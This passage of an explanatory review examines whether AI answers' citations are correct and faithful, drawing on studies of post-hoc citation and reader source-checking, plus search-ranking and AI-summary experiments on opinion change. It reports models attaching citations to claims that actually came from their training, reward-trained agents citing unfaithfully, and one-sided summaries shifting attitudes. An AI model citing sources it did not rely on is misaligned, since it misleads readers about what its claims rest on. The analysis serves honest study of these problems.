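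Citing a source the model didn't rely on does little harm when the answer is "Berlin", because the answer is right either way. It matters more for a claim like "Compulsory voting mainly helps the poor", which a reader may accept out of respect for the cited author even though it came from the model's training.

### How often the cited page supports the sentence

Correctness is easier to measure, since a checker needs only the sentence and the cited page. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang reported in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences written by early AI search engines. More recent results vary widely by task.

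*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents and required them to mark the paragraph, table or image that supported each answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got both the answer and the evidence right 76% of the time, and the best open model did so 22.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's answers earned an average grade of 87.1 out of 100, but only 59% of its responses passed on both answer and evidence. The gap between those two figures is not exactly the share of right answers with wrong evidence, because one is an average grade and the other a pass rate. Badly drawn boxes around the evidence caused at most 5% of failures. In failures where the answer was right, the models had mostly marked the wrong page or the wrong part of the right page.

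In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions online and write reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. These figures may be too low because the model that judged the citations had to count uncertain cases as failures, and the team applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test, *DRBench*, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search.

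More searching made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on search steps from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

Some errors arise because research systems divide the work among several agents, and one agent uses another's notes as its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the lead agent, which wrote the report. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were claims that its notes did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Presumably, an attribution can also be lost whenever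 one agent passes notes to another, which can turn a reported opinion into an assertion.

### Catching a citation that the model added afterwards

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer, such as who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model read five passages, answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of them. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage it had not cited, asked again, and checked whether the model cited the altered passage for the same answer.

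When answering who played Apollo Creed, Command R+ cited an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address with the actor's name added at the end. The name alone isn't evidence that the actor played the role, so a model that cites the altered article is probably just matching words.

| Passage that received the words | Insertions | Same words in the new answer | Altered passage cited |
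|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant one the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The study's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure covers only the 476 insertions into relevant, uncited passages after which the original words reappeared in the answer. The 273 cases it counts are 39% of all 702 insertions into such passages. Neither percentage measures how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

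The test also can't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken the actor's name from a genuine passage and then cited the altered one as well. Command R+ cites about three of its five documents on average, so an extra citation would not be unusual. The experiment also covered only one model and short factual questions, none of them about what is fair or worthwhile.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original one. They counted every insertion and checked how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9% on a set with web pages. In one example, the model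 stopped citing Heath Ledger's biography for his role as the Joker and cited a cartoon's plot summary instead.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the added words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

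Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested reliance more directly by replacing a number, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. An answer with the new number came from the passages, and one with the old number came from the model's memory. The share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four models that usually cited their claims gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages.

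These rates depend on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false one was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was at least 120 years off. A model may reject an absurd date and still rely on its documents when they are plausible, so the test partly measures resistance to false documents. The test also requires a number that can be altered, which rules out most value judgments.

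### Citing while writing, citing afterwards and looking inside the model

A system can add citations as it writes, or write the answer first and add them afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. On a collection of general questions, the most advanced method for citing afterwards included 75% of the expected citations and scored 42% for correctness, while citing during writing included 37% and scored 21%. On a fact-checking collection, citing during writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the expected citations, compared with 74% for citing afterwards. The team recommends citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

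Searching for citations after the answer is written is reasonable if the goal is to help readers find evidence. But Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search doesn't take into account how the model reached its answer. Switching to this method could therefore raise a system's correctness score while revealing less about what its answers rest on.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found that even citations a model adds while writing may be partly separate from its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see what made a citation appear. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's activity at the point where it wrote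 the answer was not one of the main causes. They studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer itself.

MIRAGE, a method from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ignores the model's own citations and works them out from its internals. It first calculates how much the documents changed the model's predictions at each word i of the answer:

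m_i = Σ P_i(w) × log(P_i(w) / Q_i(w)).

The sum runs over every word w the model could have written next. P_i(w) is the probability of w with the documents, and Q_i(w) is its probability without them. If the documents made no difference, m_i is zero. An obscure turnout figure would probably have a high m_i, because the model could hardly have guessed it without the documents.

For each high-scoring word in the answer, MIRAGE then measures how strongly each word in the documents pushed the model towards that word and away from the one it would have written without the documents. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the most influential words. In one answer about library alarms, the model wrote that entering a code prevents false alarms, and cited a document that said only that a code stops the siren. A standard program for checking whether a source supports a claim accepted the citation,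 but MIRAGE attached no citation to the claim.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators in about 79% to 87% of cases, depending on its settings. But the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so this agreement is better evidence of correctness than of faithfulness. Qi and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't run MIRAGE on most leading commercial models, because it needs access to their internals.

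Abbas and colleagues later compared ten ways of telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the documents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not test MIRAGE, but a method much like its first step scored 0.79. Checking whether the passages supported the claim scored 0.51. The researchers had altered the passages to contradict the remembered answers, so the score was low partly because the checking program missed contradictions that a careful reader would have noticed. With unaltered passages, though, a remembered answer would usually agree with its citation, and even a perfect checker would then find nothing wrong.

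Even the best methods were too inaccurate for warning readers, since more than half of the warnings would have been false. The methods mostly detect what a model had already learned in training. If a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, adding a document that contains this fact barely changes its predictions, whether it relies on the document or on its training.

### Scoring an answer about compulsory voting

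Value questions raise a further problem, because an answer can have perfect citations and still rest on a judgment that none of its sources made. Take the invented country where turnout rose after the government began fining non-voters. An assistant reads an electoral commission's report, a study by political scientists, a civil-liberties group's statement and a newspaper investigation, and writes this answer:

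| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout rose from 62% to 89% after the fines began. | Electoral commission | Yes |
| The gap in turnout between rich and poor districts halved. | Political scientists | Yes |
| The fine is about the price of a restaurant meal. | Electoral commission | Yes |
| A civil-liberties group regards abstaining as a right. | Civil-liberties group | Yes |
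| The gain in turnout is therefore worth the small loss of freedom. | None | No page makes this judgment |

All four citations are correct, so the answer scores 100% on that measure. If the verdict also needs a citation, four of the five sentences (80%) have the support they need. But it may not need one. The scoring instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, exempt a "summary following already cited claims". A judge who read the verdict as a summary would give the answer full marks.

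An answer's selection of points from its sources needs a separate score. Suppose the four pages contain eight points that bear on the question, four favourable to the fines and four unfavourable. The answer uses three of the favourable points (75%) and one of the unfavourable ones (25%). It leaves out that spoiled ballots doubled, that most of the people fined were poor, and that some people object to voting on religious grounds. Checking the citations would not reveal these omissions. *CiteEval* (2025) goes slightly further than most scoring methods by checking whether another source would have been better for a given sentence, but it too starts from the sentences in the answer. Scoring selection requires a list of the relevant points in the sources, like the one in PoliFrameQA.

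The weighing is even harder to score, because the verdict may depend on the pages even though none of them contains it. Suppose researchers edit the commission's report so that turnout rises only from 62% to 64%, and the assistant then concludes that the fines are not worthwhile. The report influenced the verdict, but only by supplying the size of the increase. The standard for how large an increase would justify the loss of freedom came from the assistant.

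Researchers could measure that standard by changing the turnout figure in small steps and noting where the model's verdict changes. If one model approves of the fines once turnout rises by 5 points and another only once it rises by 20, they weigh turnout against freedom differently. Both could still cite the same report, correctly and faithfully, for every figure they give.

Adding a citation to the verdict wouldn't necessarily help. Citing the commission's report for it would be incorrect, because the report gives figures and takes no position. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of legal research reports, checks for this kind of mistake separately, by testing whether a source supports the specific claim or merely shares its topic. The assistant could correctly cite a parliamentary committee that recommended compulsory voting, but it might have picked that committee to fit a verdict it already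 favoured.

Post-rationalisation is probably easier with values than with facts, because a model can find a respectable source for almost any verdict on a question like compulsory voting. A model that misremembers the capital of Germany will struggle to find a reputable page that supports its answer. Researchers could adapt the test by Abbas and colleagues by reversing the committee's recommendation. If the assistant kept its verdict and cited someone else, the verdict would not have depended on the committee.

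### Whether faithful citations would reduce the model's influence

If every citation were faithful, a model could no longer present something from its training as a source's finding. Models that read the same pages should then write more similar cited sentences. But each model could still choose which pages to look for, which facts to leave out and what verdict to add at the end.

Faithfulness would also give a one-sided set of documents more influence over the answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude's answers took roughly the average stance of the documents it received, and every citation in such answers could be faithful. The extra influence would go to whoever chose the documents, including the model if it found them with its own queries.

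Faithful citations help mainly by making a slanted answer easier to correct. Suppose a critic shows that three of the four pages cited in an answer came from campaigners for compulsory voting. Replacing those pages should change the answer if it was based on them, but if the model had only attached them to a view it already held, it might give the same answer with new links.

A model can disclose a conflict between its documents and what it remembers. In about a quarter of the cases Abbas and colleagues recorded for Qwen2.5-14B, the model gave both the altered value from the passage and the value it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong. Wallat and colleagues suggest listing "model memory" as a source when an answer comes from training. An assistant could similarly label its verdict on compulsory voting as its own judgment that doesn't come from any cited page. Readers could then discount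 the verdict, but they still wouldn't know that most of the people fined were poor.

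## Do readers check the sources, and do the answers change their views?

Faithful citations make a slanted answer easier to correct, but only if somebody opens them. Otherwise, the slant can still influence what readers think. Researchers have mostly studied source checking and persuasion in separate experiments, and much of the persuasion research concerns search rankings, not AI answers.

### How often people open the links

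Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

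These figures don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long queries, and someone who asks a simple question may be happy with a short answer anyway. Pew collected the results pages some weeks after the searches and recorded at most three links per summary, so it will have missed some clicks, but it would have had to miss a great many for clicks on sources to be common. The 1% covers searches on every subject, and people may check sources more often on a contested question like compulsory voting.

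People in experiments check somewhat more. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues paid 303 people to each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. Participants could hold the mouse over a numbered citation to see its web address, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. This is a very light check, since the address doesn't show what the page says. Of those who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

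A low click rate matters less when many people see the same answer, since one careful reader can expose a mistake. If 100,000 people see an AI Overview on compulsory voting, a 1% click rate still means 1,000 clicks. But a chatbot's reply to a personally worded question may have only one reader, so nobody will check it unless that person does.

### Do bad citations lower trust?

Citations can also affect people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigration takes jobs from citizens. Some people saw an answer with its links and others saw the same text without them. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is small but probably real, because an effect that large came up only about 3% of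 the time when the researchers randomly reshuffled people between the groups.

Li and Aral also replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one in some of the answers that had links. This made no significant difference to trust. People spent about six seconds longer on answers with links, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad ones. Google itself had made one of the mistakes, in an answer on how governments fight inflation. The answer included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article with "Deflation" in its title. Links clearly raised trust on only three questions, including this one.

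The other two were about jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. Links made no clear difference on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Perhaps people who already have a view on a subject judge an answer by whether they agree with it. If so, links would make an answer on compulsory voting more credible mainly to people who had never thought about it.

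Ding and colleagues gave some participants answers with random citations, taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. Answers with random citations still scored slightly higher than answers with none, but that difference is too small to rely on.

Differences between the two designs could explain this. Li and Aral replaced only one link, and a broken link looks normal until somebody clicks it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, every citation in the random group was irrelevant. Participants had also asked the questions themselves, so they may have cared more about the answers.

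But participants could recognise a random citation only by hovering over it, and they did that for about a tenth of the answers. Those checks alone could explain the 0.27-point drop in the average only if each one lowered a rating by about 2.7 points. Answers whose random citations people did check still averaged 7.55, compared with about 8.1 for all answers with citations. Much of the drop may therefore be chance, and the two experiments may not conflict. Only 87 people saw random citations, and the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

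In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even the valid citations played no part in producing the answers. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched Google for pages that matched it and attached the top results. These citations still made people trust the answers more.

Participants also trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may lower trust, or people may check when they are already suspicious. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, and found no loss of trust in later answers after participants had checked a random citation.

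### Search rankings and votes

The best-known experiments on search and opinion are five that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (who later led the audits of partisan bias in Google's results) published in 2015. They tested 4,556 people and called the result the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) included the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

In the first four experiments, Americans read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew, and said which one they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but in a different order depending on their group. One group saw pages favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Tony Abbott first, and a third saw the two kinds alternating. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election,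 with 2,150 voters and three candidates.

In the Indian experiment, only 0.5% of participants appeared to notice that the order was biased. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the true share was probably higher, because they asked participants only whether anything had bothered them. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that in the larger American experiment, the 8.6% who noticed the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. They may have noticed because they were reading more of the pages.

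In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the design with the 2015 British election and tested two kinds of warning. The simpler one was a banner naming the candidate the results favoured. The more detailed one also marked each result with the candidate it supported.

| What people saw | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
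|---|---|
| Biased order, no warning | 39.0% |
| Biased order with a banner | 22.1% |
| Biased order with a banner and a mark on each result | 13.8% |

The warnings led people to go further down the list, but only an alternating order removed the effect completely. The quota that Yang and colleagues used to balance a model's documents works on the same principle. A warning on an AI answer, such as "three of these four sources support compulsory voting", might also help, but someone would have to classify the sources correctly, and readers would still not see the missing arguments.

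### What "20% or more" means

The 2015 paper is famous for the claim that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Many people take this to mean that one undecided voter in five changes sides. The researchers' measure, which they call vote manipulation power (VMP), is different:

VMP = (x' - x) / x.

Here x is the number of people who, before searching, supported the candidate their list favoured, and x' is the number who did so afterwards. In *Watching the watchers*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Zweig calculates the VMP for the first experiment. In one group of 34, the list favoured one candidate, whose support rose from 8 to 22. In the other group of 34, the list favoured the opponent, whose support rose from 23 to 24. So x is 31, x' is 46, and the VMP is 15/31, or 48%. But the favoured candidates gained only 15 votes among 68 people, or 22%,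 and 14 of those votes went to the same candidate.

Zweig objects that VMP adds up the effects of manipulations favouring different candidates, although a real search company would favour only one. This matters most in the Indian experiment, which had three candidates.

| Candidate the list favoured | People in the group | Supporters before | Supporters after | Gain as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
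| Rahul Gandhi | 709 | 115 | 144 | 4.1% |
| Arvind Kejriwal | 688 | 183 | 199 | 2.3% |
| Narendra Modi | 753 | 430 | 462 | 4.2% |
| All three | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 3.6% |

The VMP is 77/728, or 10.6%, but the favoured candidates gained votes from only 3.6% of the participants. Zweig accepts that there is an effect and estimates it at 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Although the experiment had no neutral list for comparison, the effect looks real because candidates mostly lost support in the groups whose lists favoured somebody else.

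Epstein and Robertson reached 19.8% in India by leaving out the 56 people who had turned against the candidate their list favoured. They argued that a search company would know its users well enough not to show such people a biased list, which may be true, but excluding them was bound to increase the result. They could also point to their American experiments, where the VMP was between 37% and 63%, although those participants knew very little about the candidates and had no stake in the election.

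An even larger figure, 80%, comes from dividing participants into many small groups and reporting the one that moved most, which Zweig compares to throwing dice until a run of sixes comes up. Zweig traces the figure to India, but the paper places it in the earlier experiments. The highest Indian figure was 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala, with a margin of error of about 26 points. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from the same research programme, still describes the original result as a shift of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

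However, Zweig's critique is too hard on the formula that the researchers use to estimate the effect on an election:

W = i × u × VMP.

W is the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn, i is the share of voters who are online, and u is the share of online voters who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, then W is 2%. Zweig rejects this calculation because VMP isn't the share of undecided voters who change sides. But suppose 100 undecided voters are split evenly between two candidates, and ten of them switch to the favoured candidate. That candidate's votes rise by 20%, from 50 to 60. The candidate also gains a 20-vote lead, because each switch takes a vote from the other side. A VMP of 20% can therefore be a fair estimate of the change in the margin, even though only 10% of these voters changed their minds.

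All this concerns what a biased ranking could do. According to Communications of the ACM, Epstein acknowledges that there is no evidence that any search company has tried to manipulate election rankings. But a ranking can put one side's pages first without being deliberately biased.

### From rankings to AI answers

Biased rankings can also move opinions on subjects other than elections, at least among undecided people, according to work from the same research programme. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of search results on debated topics, by Draws and colleagues, for the finding that attitudes can shift when results overrepresent some viewpoints. Overrepresentation is closer than reordering to what happens in an AI answer. Participants in the election experiments could scroll down and read the other side, while someone who reads a summary of four pages,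 three of them by supporters of compulsory voting, may never see the opponents' best arguments.

Wang and colleagues reused the search results and rankings from that earlier study, added new topics, and combined the results pages with AI-generated podcasts. They asked 483 people about their attitudes before, during and after the session. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, guns and refugees. Every results page also had a short AI overview, so the study can't show how much the overview contributed to these changes.

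*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 study, tested a direct answer separately by adding an answer box to a biased list of results. The vote manipulation power (VMP) rose from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The ranking was already biased, so the box had little room to add to the slant. The box also reduced the number of results people opened, from an average of 4.3 to 3.4.

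Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on current AI summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some people also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o wrote from those results after being told to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

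The summaries contained only information already on the page, which people who saw no summary could also read, so the experiment tested informational bias almost in isolation. The table gives the average shift towards the summary's side, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no summary.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (for example, whether raw milk is good or bad) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
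| Intention to use the product | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Support for a policy on it | 0.04 | 0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 0.4 points on the six-point attitude scale, is modest. It would make the average reader of a benefits summary more supportive of compulsory voting than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. But the two summaries moved readers in opposite directions, leaving them roughly half a standard deviation apart after seeing the same 12 results. If one company's model stressed the benefits of compulsory voting and another's stressed the costs, both citing the same pages, their readers might end up a similar distance apart.

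The last row is the most relevant to influence over values. Whether the state should restrict the sale of raw milk depends on how much risk people should be free to take, as well as on the health evidence. A short list of harms shifted people's support for such policies, while a list of benefits made no clear difference. So facts alone can change people's judgment about what the law should be. This isn't necessarily bad, since people ought to consider health risks, but it is a problem here because GPT-4o had been instructed to leave out half of the evidence on the page, and did.

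Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle slightly increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. The benefits summaries had a larger effect on people who knew less about the subject. A one-sided answer on compulsory voting might therefore influence a British reader who has never thought about it more than an Australian who has voted under it for thirty years.

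Xu and colleagues showed people a static page with results they could not click. In real life, a few readers would have opened a link and perhaps found the opposing view. GPT-4o's instructions also made the summaries more one-sided than most AI answers. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied mostly reduced political slant, so a typical answer on a contested topic would probably change people's views less than Xu's summaries did.

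### How long the change lasts, and what citations add

None of these results shows a lasting change of mind. In the election experiments, people voted again right after searching, and Xu and colleagues asked for people's views right after they saw the page. Wang and colleagues measured attitudes three times, but all in one session. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, also took their measurements immediately, but they measured trust and did not ask whether anyone's opinion had changed.

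Epstein and Robertson could not rule out that the effect was temporary, since attitude changes in the laboratory sometimes fade within hours. They expected repeated exposure over weeks to make the change stronger and more stable. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 study from the same programme, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. This supports their prediction of a stronger change, but doesn't show that the change lasts. It also matters whether people meet the same slant every time. People who always use one company's assistant probably will, though they may not if they also read newspapers and argue with friends.

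Even a change of view that lasts only a few hours can matter, for example when a voter asks an assistant about a referendum on the morning of the vote. These experiments provide very little evidence either way about values that people hold for years, such as how much weight to give liberty.

These experiments also don't show whether citations make a slanted answer more persuasive. The ones that varied the citations measured trust, and the one with AI summaries measured attitudes but didn't vary the citations. Greater trust may lead to greater persuasion. In the study by Xu and colleagues, each extra point of general trust in AI was associated with 0.25 points more attitude change from a benefits summary, but trust had no clear association with attitude change from a harms summary.

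A very rough calculation suggests that citations would have a small effect. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust by 0.09 points. If this trust worked like general trust in AI, the increase would add about 0.02 points to a shift of roughly 0.4. But the two kinds of trust are different, the scales don't quite match, and people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons, so the true figure could be much larger or zero.

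An experiment could test whether citations make an answer more persuasive. It would give people the same one-sided answer about compulsory voting with relevant links, random links or no links, and ask for their views immediately and a month later. If views changed equally in all three groups, the citations would not be making the answer more persuasive, and they would mainly help the few readers who open them.
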